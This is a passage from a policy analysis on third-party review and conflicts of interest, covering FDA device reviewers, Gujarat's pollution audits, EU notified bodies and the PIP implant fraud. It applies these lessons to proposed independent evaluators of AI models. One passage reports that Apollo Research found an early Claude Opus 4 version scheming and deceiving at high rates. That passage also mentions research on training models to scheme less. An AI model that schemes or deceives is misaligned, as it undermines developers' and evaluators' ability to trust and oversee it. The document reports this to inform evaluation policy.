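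The FDA also competes with outside reviewers for some of the easiest work. The agency aims to decide Special 510(k)s, which cover changes to a manufacturer's own device, within 30 days. An outside reviewer can't beat that, because the FDA may take 30 days after the outside review ends. Rechen listed Special 510(k)s among the submissions for which manufacturers should hesitate to use an outside reviewer.

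In August 2021, the FDA withdrew one reviewer's accreditation because of fraud. Miller and colleagues say this added to industry's concerns, but most of the decline had already happened.

### Proposals to require or reward outside review

Miller and colleagues propose sending some device types to outside reviewers by default, which would address the reviewers' shortage of business. If the FDA had sent them 10 percent of its fiscal 2025 submissions, they would have received about 415 files instead of 67, enough for several organizations to keep specialist staff.

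It would also remove a useful warning sign. When manufacturers can go elsewhere, the FDA can infer from low use that something is wrong with the price, speed or quality of outside review. A reviewer with guaranteed customers has less reason to fix such problems. Publishing performance figures, which Miller and colleagues also want, would only partly replace the pressure of losing customers.

They also suggest several ways to make the outside route more attractive:

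- cap a reviewer's price at, for example, 80 percent of the FDA's fee once outsiders handle more than half of a product category
- cut the FDA's deadline for acting on a recommendation from 30 days to 21
- set a target of 60 days for reviews of class I devices
- reward participating manufacturers with something like the priority review vouchers that drug companies can earn for work on neglected diseases
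- let review organizations advise small manufacturers too, with a barrier between their consultants and their reviewers

The first two would probably do little. At current rates, an 80 percent cap would be about $22,900 for a large company and $5,700 for a small one, which might not cover a careful review. Miller and colleagues warn that detailed price rules could stop reviewers from offering extra help to new manufacturers. Cutting nine days from the FDA's deadline would help only files that now use the full 30 days, and the whole process averages 128 days. Allowing consulting might attract more small companies, but it would weaken one of the program's main protections against conflicts of interest.

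The government and industry have chosen none of this for now. The FDA's draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 keep the program voluntary and set no target for how many files it should handle.

### What would bring AI developers in

California's SB 813 resembles the inspection program more than it resembles 510(k) review. Developers don't have to have their models assessed, so one that hires an IVO is paying for scrutiny it could avoid. A critical report might also help someone who later sues the company. Judging by the device programs, few developers would volunteer, except those that expect a good report and have customers or investors to show it to.

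Legal protection could change that, and its strength matters a great deal. Take a developer that sees a 2 percent chance each year of a $500 million lawsuit over harm from its model, with a 50 percent chance of losing. Its expected loss is $5 million a year. The numbers are invented, but they show how differently the successive versions of SB 813 would have worked:

| Effect of a favorable assessment | Assumed chance of losing afterwards | Value to the developer per year |
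|---|---|---|
| Complete defense, as in the first AI version | 0% | $5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $2 million |
| Relevant evidence, as in the enacted law | 48% | $0.2 million |

If an assessment costs $1 million, the first two versions would attract this developer and the enacted one wouldn't.

Injured people bear the cost of legal protection, because the developer's $5 million saving is money they would otherwise have recovered. That may be a fair trade if the assessment prevents enough injuries, but a lenient assessment would leave the public with the same risks and less compensation. The protection is also worth most to the developers most likely to be sued, and attracting them is good only if the evaluator is willing to fail them. So a state that offers strong protection has to be much surer of its evaluators than one that offers little, and California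 has not yet designated any.

Letting one assessment replace several would be a safer incentive. GAO found that the prospect of fewer inspections was one of the main attractions for manufacturers, and the Single Audit Program made that benefit dependable. Technology companies already complain about a patchwork of state rules on AI. If New York enacted its bill for yearly verification and accepted reports from California's IVOs, developers would have a reason to use an IVO even though California doesn't require it. The states would first have to agree on what an assessment covers, because New York's verifier would check a developer's promises, while California's IVO would assess a system's risks.

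A legal requirement is the more reliable way to get developers to take part, but it wouldn't guarantee evaluators enough work. New York's bill would apply only to large frontier developers, and there are few of them. If there were ten, they would need ten reports a year in total. In device review, 67 files weren't enough to sustain a healthy market. An AI assessment is a much bigger job than reviewing a 35-page file, so a few clients might support a few evaluators, but probably not a wide choice of them, as Hadfield and Clark concede.

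New York's bill does avoid one of the inspection program's mistakes. It would let developers hire any financially independent verifier until the end of 2028, so new firms could do paid work before they needed accreditation. The FDA's private inspectors had to finish their training first, and that training depended on manufacturers letting them in, which they had no obligation to do.

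## Conflicts of interest when the manufacturer pays the reviewer

A private reviewer that depends on manufacturers' fees needs their repeat business. It can win that business by working quickly and competently, or by being a little less demanding than it should be. A field experiment on pollution audits in India provides the best evidence that this conflict of interest matters, and that changing who picks and pays the auditor can help a great deal. The FDA's third-party program provides much weaker evidence. Its one proven scandal involved forgery, and the victims included a paying client.

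### How payment can affect an honest judgment

Suppose a manufacturer changes the inner layer of its surgical mask and submits a fluid-resistance test done on fewer masks than usual. A competent reviewer could defend either accepting the result or asking for a larger test, which would take the manufacturer six weeks.

Suppose the reviewer charges $15,000 per file and expects this manufacturer to send three files a year for the next four years, worth $180,000 in total. If asking for the test makes the manufacturer 10 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, the request costs the reviewer $18,000 on average, more than the fee for the current file. These figures are invented, but repeat business will often be worth more than the current fee. A rule against paying more for a favorable result doesn't remove this incentive not to ask.

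A conflict of interest can influence reviewers without their knowing it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged a set of ambiguous accounting cases. Some were asked to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and they were about 30 percent more likely to judge that the accounts followed the rules. No company had actually paid them, so imagining the relationship was apparently enough to affect their judgment.

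Dependence on a single client makes the problem worse. Most FDA reviewers get so few files that one manufacturer could easily supply most of their income from the program. Consulting also creates a conflict, because a reviewer that helped write a file as a consultant would have to criticize its own work and might hope to sell more advice.

The 510(k) program limits this conflict of interest because the manufacturer needs clearance from the FDA, and a favorable recommendation is only a step toward it. If the reviewer lets a weak test through and the FDA notices, the file goes on hold and the manufacturer loses time. A sensible manufacturer therefore wants a reviewer about as strict as the FDA. Leniency helps the manufacturer only where the agency is likely to miss the problem or defer to the reviewer. This may explain why the public record shows so little obvious bias, although outside reviewers'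 recommendations were all favorable, which would also be consistent with a biased program.

### The FDA's safeguards

Some of the program's independence rules are legal requirements under section 523, as printed in the U.S. Code. Others are recommendations in the FDA's 2024 guidance, which reviewers may depart from if they satisfy the law another way.

| Safeguard | Status | Known use |
|---|---|---|
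| No ownership by a device company and no financial ties to one | Law | A condition of accreditation |
| No review by anyone who worked for the manufacturer, or for a firm that helped prepare the file, in the past 12 months | Recommendation | Left mainly to the reviewer's own procedures |
| No help in preparing submissions | Recommendation | The same |
| Yearly public disclosure on conflicts of interest | Law | Covers compliance with the rules, not clients or fees |
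| Records of fee arrangements open to the FDA | Law | The FDA can demand copies within 15 days |
| Limits on a manufacturer's choice of reviewer | FDA policy | Apparently none |
| Periodic audits of reviewers | Law | 25 audits |
| Withdrawal of accreditation | Law | One reviewer, in 2021 |

The FDA also asks each reviewer's most senior responsible person to attest, before the reviewer accepts any file, that its conflict-of-interest policies are in force. Every file then comes with a signed statement that the reviewer still meets the standards. If the manufacturer disputes an FDA decision, the reviewer is supposed to stay neutral and not argue the client's case. Outside experts the reviewer hires must be as free of conflicts as its own staff.

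These rules deal well with ties outside the review, such as shares in the manufacturer or a recent job there. But the 12-month gap covers only past jobs, so it doesn't stop someone from approving a company's file in May and joining the company in June. California's AB 1405 partly addresses this by forbidding auditors to seek a job with the client during the audit.

The rule on consulting is hard to apply because reviewers are supposed to point out gaps in a file, and manufacturers naturally ask how to fill them. Telling the manufacturer that a fluid-resistance test is missing is part of the review, but designing the test is consulting. Much useful advice falls between the two, and the FDA relies on keeping the manufacturer's documents separate from the reviewer's to show who wrote what.

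The FDA says it will consider limiting a manufacturer's choice of reviewer if business relationships call a reviewer's objectivity into question, such as when a contract provides a significant share of the reviewer's income. This is the only rule aimed directly at dependence on one client. But the public can't tell when the FDA ought to use it, because the yearly disclosures don't have to show how much each manufacturer pays.

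The FDA has supervised reviewers less closely than its list of powers suggests. In September 2026, GAO reported that the FDA had carried out 25 periodic audits of its reviewers but had never set time frames for completing an audit or telling the reviewer the results. GAO recommended that it set them. A reviewer with a serious weakness could in principle keep working for a long time while an audit remained open.

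The supervision is not cheap either. According to GAO, the FDA received about $8 million to run the program in fiscal years 2023 to 2027, or $1.6 million a year. At the recent pace of about 71 files a year, that is roughly $22,600 per file. The full user fee for a direct submission was $26,067 in fiscal 2026. The money also pays for accreditation and much else besides checks on conflicts, but these figures suggest that a small delegated program can cost the government nearly as much per file as the fee it gives up.

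Even if these rules were perfectly enforced, the basic conflict would remain, because section 523 itself has the manufacturer choose and pay the reviewer. The FDA can't switch the program to randomly assigned or centrally paid reviewers on its own, but Congress could when it next renews the program.

### The firm that forged its reviewer

Accelerated Device Approval Services, a Miami company, applied for accreditation on June 28, 2018. It named Konrad Kobel as its final reviewer, who independently checks the product specialist's work before a file goes to the FDA. According to the CV the company supplied, Kobel had worked in the device industry for more than 30 years and had been a vice president at the manufacturer Aesculap AG. The FDA accredited the company 53 days after it applied.

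Kobel had never worked at the company. According to the FDA's *Notice of Intent to Withdraw Accreditation* (2021), the company altered his CV and forged his signature in its application and on 31 submissions. Based on GAO's yearly counts, the whole program received roughly 210 submissions between the company's accreditation and that notice, so about one in seven had the forged signature. It's unclear who, if anyone, did the final reviews.

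According to the FDA's final letter to the company (2021), staff uncovered the deception when they found and called the real Kobel, whose career resembled the one on the CV. On March 11, 2020, he told them he had never reviewed files for the program. Through him, they located an old Aesculap submission with his genuine signature, which didn't match the one from the company. On March 20, he confirmed in writing that he had neither written the CV nor let anyone use his name.

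The company had also been misleading a client called Cryptych, which was waiting for a decision on a device named NuroChek. According to emails forwarded to the FDA, the company told Cryptych in December 2019 that it had spoken with "the FDA reviewer", who wanted more people in a usability test. In January it raised the number. In February it said the reviewer thought Cryptych should withdraw the file, fix two problems and start again. But the company didn't send the file to the FDA until March 19, 2020, so no FDA reviewer could have asked for any of this.

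The company responded with 38 questions for a hearing. It said it had no reason to doubt its employee's identity, and that he had confirmed it when asked but refused to supply proof because he was "offended". It also suggested that FDA staff might have tampered with the signature. On Cryptych, the company blamed a misunderstanding, saying it had called its reviewers "FDA reviewers" to avoid confusion because the client kept using that phrase. The FDA's chief scientist pointed out that pay stubs or tax forms would have settled whether a second Konrad Kobel existed. Even if an employee had fooled the company, it had a duty to know who its final reviewer was. She denied the hearing and withdrew the accreditation on August 13, 2021.

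That was almost 17 months after Kobel's written statement. An accreditation lasts three years, and this one was due to expire a week later, although the company had applied to renew it. In its short public announcement, the FDA said only that the company was "substantially not in compliance" with the program's requirements, and didn't mention forgery. The company is the only entry on the list of withdrawn reviewers in the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status*.

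This episode is poor evidence that manufacturers' money buys approval. Cryptych paid for a review and got false information, demands for more testing, and months of delay. The rules on ownership, past employment and fees wouldn't have caught the fraud, because the review company lied about its staff. A call to the final reviewer before accreditation probably would have. California will also have to judge whether IVO applicants have enough technical staff, and it should check that the people they list actually work there.

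### Falsified laboratory data

Manufacturers also choose and pay the laboratories that test their devices, and the FDA has found repeated dishonesty in this testing. In a February 2024 letter, the agency reminded companies to verify outside test results before submitting them (*Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions*, 2024). RAPS (2025) reported that the suspect data came from laboratories in China and India, among other places.

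The FDA has since named three Chinese laboratories. It announced that it had sent warning letters to Mid-Link Technology Testing and an institute at Soochow University in September 2024 for poor laboratory oversight and violations in animal care, and that it later sent both laboratories letters about copied or falsified data. Inspectors visited the third, CCIC Huatongwei, in January 2025, and the FDA sent it a warning letter that June (*CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd*, 2025). Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates a notice covering all three laboratories to June 25, 2026.

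The FDA concluded that each laboratory had "in several instances" copied another study's results or submitted data that were false or otherwise invalid. According to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, it now rejects every study from all three until they fix the problems. The FDA hasn't said that the manufacturers knew. Copying saves a laboratory the cost of doing the test, so one that copies results may be cheating its client as well as the agency.

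The penalty is unusually strong because it also affects honest customers. A mask maker can't use even genuine results if they come from a laboratory on the list. That's harsh, but it gives manufacturers a reason to look for a trustworthy laboratory and not just a cheap one, whereas a client normally has little to lose from an overly generous tester.

These cases also show a limit on what even a fully independent 510(k) reviewer can do. A well-copied test report looks like any other. RAPS reported that identical or nearly identical results from different dates exposed Mid-Link. Finding such matches requires comparing files, and an outside reviewer sees only its own clients' files, while the FDA holds every manufacturer's.

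The FDA's remedy is its voluntary Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment, under which approved bodies assess whether laboratories are competent to run particular standard tests. In Compliance's *FDA Warns Manufacturers to Scrutinize Third-Party Testing Data* reports that the agency advises manufacturers to use laboratories in the scheme but warns that accreditation doesn't rule out fraud. An accreditor can establish that a laboratory is able to do a test properly, but can't easily establish that it did so on a given occasion.

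### When the agency hires the reviewer

The outside organization that reviewed COVID-19 tests worked for the FDA, not for the test makers, many of which were new to FDA regulation. The agency kept the novel requests, such as those for tests that people could use at home without a prescription, and sent the organization more than a hundred of the others. By then, the agency had seen enough similar tests to know what evidence it wanted, and had published templates for developers.

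The contractor could still talk to the test maker and get it to fix problems. But the contractor had no reason to worry about losing that company's business, because its next assignment would come from the FDA. For diagnostic tests, the FDA can also have companies send requests directly to a contractor the agency has named.

A contractor can recommend to the FDA whether a product may be effective, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and what conditions should apply. The FDA decides without the contractor's advice whether adequate alternatives already exist, because it usually knows more about that. It is sensible to have the contractor judge only the file and leave the wider situation to the agency.

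In December 2022, Congress clarified the FDA's power to use outsiders in this way for diagnostic tests and told it to issue guidance on pay, information sharing and conflicts of interest. The agency doesn't plan to pick contractors before an emergency starts because it can't know what expertise it will need, but that means it will have to find, vet and train them when it's busiest.

The number of reviews completed in the pandemic program doesn't measure their quality, so it doesn't prove that agency payment works. Agency payment also puts pressure on reviewers, because a contractor that wants another contract has reason to give the FDA what it seems to want, which in an emergency may be speed. That pressure seems less worrying than a manufacturer's, because the FDA has to answer for an unsafe test and a manufacturer profits from selling one.

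### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest test of who should pay the reviewer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year and send a report to the state regulator. As in the 510(k) program, the company chose and paid the auditor.

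The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years. The rest kept the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements at the same plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

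Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit. They reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the standard for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. The difference can't just come from the reform attracting more honest or more skillful people, because the same auditors behaved differently when the incentives changed.

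Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. That is a modest change for the average plant, relative to how much plants typically differ from one another. The new system didn't tighten the legal limits or raise the fines, so better information was apparently enough to make some plants expect penalties.

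Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment and central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may account for much of the effect, since an auditor who knows that someone might check the same chimney next week has a good reason to be honest even if the plant is paying. Proposals for pooled fees that cite Gujarat should therefore include repeat measurements too.

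The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to American device review. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false values for something they could measure objectively. A 510(k) reviewer mostly makes judgments on which honest people differ, and the FDA looks at every file afterward. A reform would therefore have less outright lying to remove, and bias would be harder to measure. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that professional standards alone will keep client-paid reviewers honest.

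A similar reform of device review looks feasible. Manufacturers could pay their fee to the FDA, which would assign each file at random to a reviewer qualified for that type of device and pay the reviewer a fixed amount. FDA staff could then independently repeat a sample of the reviews. Two organizations handle nearly all the files, so the random choice would often be between just those two, but it would still end the reviewer's need to please the client. However, manufacturers could no longer reward faster or more expert reviewers, so the FDA would have to do that itself.

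### How AI evaluators get money, work and access

METR, a US nonprofit that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, has tried to avoid conflicts of interest by relying on donations. It has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so a harsh report shouldn't cost it a fee. It has, however, accepted free model access and computing credits.

METR could still lose access to models. An outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it in, and no US law requires this. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 gives an example of the terms. OpenAI gave METR access about four weeks before release, along with some of the model's reasoning and answers to questions about how the company had trained it. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before METR published it. METR disclosed this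 and noted that its other published reports hadn't needed such approval.

For METR, the need for access therefore creates some of the same pressure that repeat fees create in device review. The pressure may even be stronger, because an evaluator shut out by one leading AI developer loses a sizable part of its field, while a 510(k) reviewer that loses one manufacturer can look for another among thousands. Donors can also create pressure, especially if they have firm views about AI risk or investments in AI companies.

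Apollo Research, a British organization that tests whether models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, has a closer relationship with developers. It started with philanthropic money and has also done commercial work. In 2025 it published research with OpenAI on training models to scheme less, while also evaluating OpenAI's models before release. Such joint research may be the best way to learn how to detect deception, but an evaluator that helped develop a safety method has some stake in finding that it works. This kind of stake is why the FDA tells its reviewers not to help prepare files.

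An evaluator with close ties to a developer can still criticize it. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing that version even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, and said it had dealt with the problem before release. This case doesn't show how often developers receive such findings and leave them out of their system cards.

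OpenAI described its own practice in *Strengthening Our Safety Ecosystem with External Testing* (2025). It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or model credits, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. The company chooses whom to invite, has assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and checks what they want to publish for confidential information and factual accuracy. These rules are reasonable, but they are the kind Gujarat's experience gives us most reason to doubt, because the company under review controls selection, payment and future work.

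The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to the FDA's pandemic model, since taxpayers fund it. In 2023, as the Frontier AI Taskforce, it also partnered with ARC Evals (now METR) and Apollo. But its access to unreleased models has rested on voluntary agreements with developers. The FDA had more leverage. Early in the pandemic it let some companies sell tests before authorizing them, but it could still refuse authorization and order a test off the market.

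| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | What pressure remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA third-party review | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Hope of repeat business |
| FDA emergency review | FDA | FDA | Hope of another FDA contract |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random draw | Central pool | Bribes, which repeat measurements can expose |
| METR | Developer and METR agree | Mainly donors | Need for access to the next model |
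| OpenAI's paid assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | Repeat business and access |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer and institute agree | UK government | Need for voluntary access |

SB 813 and New York's bill ban fees that depend on the result, but this addresses only part of the conflict of interest, because the company still chooses and pays its evaluator. A developer also has less reason than a mask maker to want a strict review, because no official decides whether its model can be released. If the developer needs a report only to show to customers or a court, a lenient one may serve it better.

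The small number of developers also makes it almost unavoidable that evaluators will depend on individual clients. If ten developers each bought one assessment a year from one of five evaluators, the average evaluator would have two clients and get half its assessment income from each. The FDA's standard is that a significant share of income from one manufacturer raises doubts about a reviewer's independence, so all five evaluators would be suspect. Limiting a developer's choice of evaluator wouldn't help much, since the other evaluators would be just as dependent on their clients.

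Anthropic's proposal to provide or pool money for evaluators would therefore fix a real problem, and the Gujarat results support it. But even with pooled money, an evaluator still depends on the developer if the developer decides who gets access, for how long, and what they may publish. New York's bill would require developers to give the verifier the material it needs. An AI version of the Gujarat reform would go further. A public body would assign the evaluator, guarantee its access, and have a second team repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model. Rerunning a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is much like measuring the same chimney twice, but it is much harder to check a judgment that the model is safe enough to release.

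## Europe, where private bodies make the decision

In the European Union, a notified body decides whether a higher-risk medical device meets the law, and if it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can start selling the device. The EU has no equivalent of the official in the FDA's program who can still catch a problem that the outside reviewer missed.

Private bodies have reviewed and approved medical devices in Europe since the 1990s. Europe's record suggests that the evidence reviewers must see and the use of unannounced factory inspections matter at least as much as who makes the final decision. It also shows that stricter control of private reviewers can leave too few of them to serve the market.

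### What a notified body does

As under the AI Act, the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a national authority supervises that body. Each notified body can review only the kinds of device its designation covers, but a manufacturer can use a suitable body from any EU country.

How much a notified body checks depends on the device. An ordinary surgical mask is in Europe's lowest risk class, so its manufacturer can declare that it meets the law without using a notified body. If the mask is sterile, a notified body checks only the parts of the process that concern sterility. For an infusion pump, it audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical files. For a breast implant, which is in the highest class, it also examines the design of the particular product.

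A notified body does the work of both a 510(k) reviewer and a factory inspector, then makes the decision that the FDA would make in the US. It also handles much riskier products than the FDA's outside reviewers do. Its certificate lasts up to five years and lets the manufacturer put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The body must keep auditing the manufacturer while the certificate is valid, and national authorities can still order a dangerous device off the market.

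The European and US systems also apply different legal standards, which complicates every comparison between them. According to a systematic review of research on both systems, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012), European manufacturers had to show that a device worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. They could often do this with less testing than the FDA required for premarket approval.

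### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017). More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received the implants before they came off the market in 2010 (FDAnews, *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*, 2015).

PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing and certification company, as its notified body. TÜV examined the implant's design file and audited PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that his staff hid the evidence before TÜV arrived.

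Checking the invoices might have been enough. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each, so it needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, the auditor should ask where the other 20 tonnes came from. TÜV didn't do this calculation, and the rules at the time didn't clearly require it to.

French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

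A surprise visit, a look at the accounts or a laboratory test of implants from the shelf could have exposed PIP earlier, and either a public or a private body could have done any of these. The case therefore doesn't prove that a public official should have the last word. An official who only reread TÜV's file would have found a description of a proper implant, and the FDA doesn't inspect a factory before clearing a 510(k).

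Private payment may still have made such checks less likely. As long as the rules left these checks to the notified body's discretion, a body that did more of them risked losing customers. That incentive would have existed even if TÜV neither knew about the fraud nor wanted to help PIP.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000 and for any future losses. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A court in Frankenthal dismissed the claim in 2013 and an appeals court agreed (CMS, 2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the device rules required of a notified body.

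The answer, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017) summarizes, had three parts:

- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
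- Its role existed to protect patients, but national law decided whether patients could sue it for failing in that role.

The duty to act on evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a body that never examines a manufacturer's accounts or tests its products is unlikely to find evidence that the manufacturer is hiding.

Leaving liability to national law also meant that courts could reach different results on the same conduct. Taylor Wessing (2017), a law firm, asked whether the ruling had created more uncertainty than it removed. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because nothing had given TÜV reason to suspect PIP. In another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients.

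French courts overturned earlier rulings on TÜV's liability more than once. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Yeo (2015), in *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*, reported that an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment on July 2, 2015, and dismissed claims by foreign distributors and more than 3,000 other people. France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 an appeals court in Paris found TÜV negligent.

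The PIP cases suggest that the threat of lawsuits is an unreliable way to replace some of the pressure that an official's final check puts on a reviewer. A notified body deciding in 2005 whether to pay for a surprise inspection could not have known which country's courts would judge it, and the Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud was exposed.

### Safety in Europe and the United States

Defenders of the European system argue that it gave patients new devices sooner without making them less safe. The evidence for earlier access is fairly good, at least for high-risk devices. Kramer and colleagues describe an industry-linked study of 46 devices that needed premarket approval in the US. Europe approved them about three years earlier on average.

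For devices that used the 510(k) route, the same study found an average European lead of about four months, which had shrunk to 18 days by 2010. Of 105 such devices that needed no new clinical data, the US cleared 65 before Europe did. The study used a convenience sample of 12 companies, and Kramer and colleagues warn that its methods are obscure and probably favor the industry's view. Even so, Europe's lead was large only where the FDA demanded much more evidence, so that demand probably explains most of the lead. If private decision-making were the main reason, the lead should have been large for simpler devices too.

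Earlier access can save lives. From 2007, European doctors could implant a new kind of aortic heart valve through an artery, while the FDA first approved one in November 2011. Among patients too ill for open surgery in the trial behind that approval, 31 percent of those who received the valve died within a year, compared with 51 percent of those who received standard treatment. But European regulators didn't have this result in 2007. The trial produced the evidence the FDA wanted, and European patients then benefited from that evidence too.

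The FDA rejected some devices that had already won approval in Europe. Ralph Jugo, a consultant, followed 42 applications that went before FDA advisory committees. He confirmed that 23 of the devices won approval in both Europe and the United States, always in Europe first and by an average of three and a half years. The FDA rejected another five after their European approval, or 18 percent of the 28 devices that he knew had both European approval and an FDA decision. Rejection doesn't prove that a device was dangerous, since the FDA's reasons included badly designed trials and missing data. Jugo also had to estimate some of the European dates.

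The defenders' main evidence on safety is a count of recalls by the Boston Consulting Group, also reported in the review by Kramer and colleagues. It estimated that Europe had about 105 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009. Three separate American counts for the same years give 113, 118 and 140. The gap between the European estimate and the lowest American count is smaller than the range of the American counts, so the two regions do look similar.

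That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Many companies sell the same device in both markets, and a company that finds a dangerous fault will usually recall the device everywhere. This would make the two totals similar even if one system let through more bad products. Europe also had more approved devices, so equal totals would imply a lower recall rate there. But a low rate can mean either safe devices or poor detection, and outsiders could rarely tell which. When researchers asked manufacturers for data on devices withdrawn or recalled in the UK between 2006 and 2010, only 2 percent supplied any.

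A later study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues, published in the *BMJ* in 2016, took the better approach of following individual devices. It tracked 309 heart, orthopedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010.

| Where the device was first approved | Devices | Devices with a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including devices never approved in the US | 232 | 62 (27%) |
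| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

In the study, devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls after adjustment for other differences. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true ratio could be modest or very large.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim of equal safety, but it doesn't isolate the effect of private reviewers. Every device in the study had a European certificate, but the safer ones had passed FDA review first, usually with more supporting evidence. Manufacturers may also have taken their most novel and least predictable products to Europe first. A public European agency applying the same lenient standard might have produced the same result.

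The defenders are therefore right that Europe got important devices earlier, but probably wrong that safety did not suffer. Whether earlier access was worth the added risk depends on the device. Three extra years of access to a heart valve that prevents many deaths could outweigh the harm from quite a few recalls, while early access to a breast implant no better than existing ones offers patients very little.

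### Tighter control of the reviewers

After PIP, the EU considered taking the decision on the riskiest devices away from notified bodies, but it kept private certification and tried to improve the certifiers. In April 2013, members of the European Parliament's health committee split over central approval before sale, according to Citeline's *EU Parliament's Public Health Committee Debates Device Reform Proposal*. Closer supervision of notified bodies was much less controversial. Three months later, another committee voted 32 to 0 for a package that included it, Citeline's *European Parliament Committee Proposes Enhanced Device Reg Reforms* reported.

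The most important change was the joint assessment, which began in 2013. Experts from the European Commission and other EU countries joined the national authority in examining each notified body on site. Previously, a country's own authority decided whether a notified body was good enough, and some authorities were stricter than others. Undercover journalists had also found bodies willing to consider approving a plainly flawed hip implant. The number of notified bodies for devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 in the few years after 2013. Some lost their designation or left the market, while others stayed with a narrower designation.

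The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made these controls permanent and added to them. Every existing notified body had to reapply under stricter requirements on staff, clinical expertise and independence. Notified bodies must audit each manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and test samples of its products. PIP's fraud lasted most of a decade, so under this rule TÜV would have had to make at least one surprise visit. For some of the riskiest devices, the notified body must also send its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of independent experts. The panel's opinion isn't binding, but a body that departs from it must explain why.

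### The shortage of notified bodies

The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. By May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had been designated under it. They had much more work than before because manufacturers of devices already on sale needed new certificates, and the regulation required more clinical evidence and moved some products into higher risk classes. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the regulation and issued 1,990 certificates.

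The old certificates were originally due to expire by May 2024. In late 2022 a European Parliament committee told the Commission that another delay was "inevitable" and should depend on a device's risk, according to Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR*. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others, if manufacturers had applied for a new certificate in time. It also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that the Commission wanted to prevent shortages and give notified bodies and manufacturers time to catch up.

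Stricter accreditation was only one cause of the queue. Even 80 good notified bodies would have struggled to recertify so many devices at once, and some manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. But the EU reduced the number of reviewers and increased the work per file at the same time. The extensions partly defeated the purpose of the reform by keeping devices on sale that were certified under the weaker rules, some of them by notified bodies that never qualified under the new ones.

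The supply of bodies took years to recover, but by 2025 about 50 were designated for medical devices. A body needs specialists before it can be accredited, and it has to pay them while it waits. The FDA's factory inspection program had a similar problem with training, though a lack of customers did more damage there.

New York's bill on AI verifiers could leave as little as six months between the state's deadline for writing accreditation rules and the date when accreditation becomes compulsory. The EU originally allowed three years and still fell far short. New York would need only a handful of verifiers, but if the first two applicants failed, there might be no others. The state could delay the requirement until a set number of verifiers had qualified. Developers that disliked the requirement would then benefit from a shortage, so the state would also need to set a final date for the requirement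 to take effect.

### The Commission's proposal to simplify the rules

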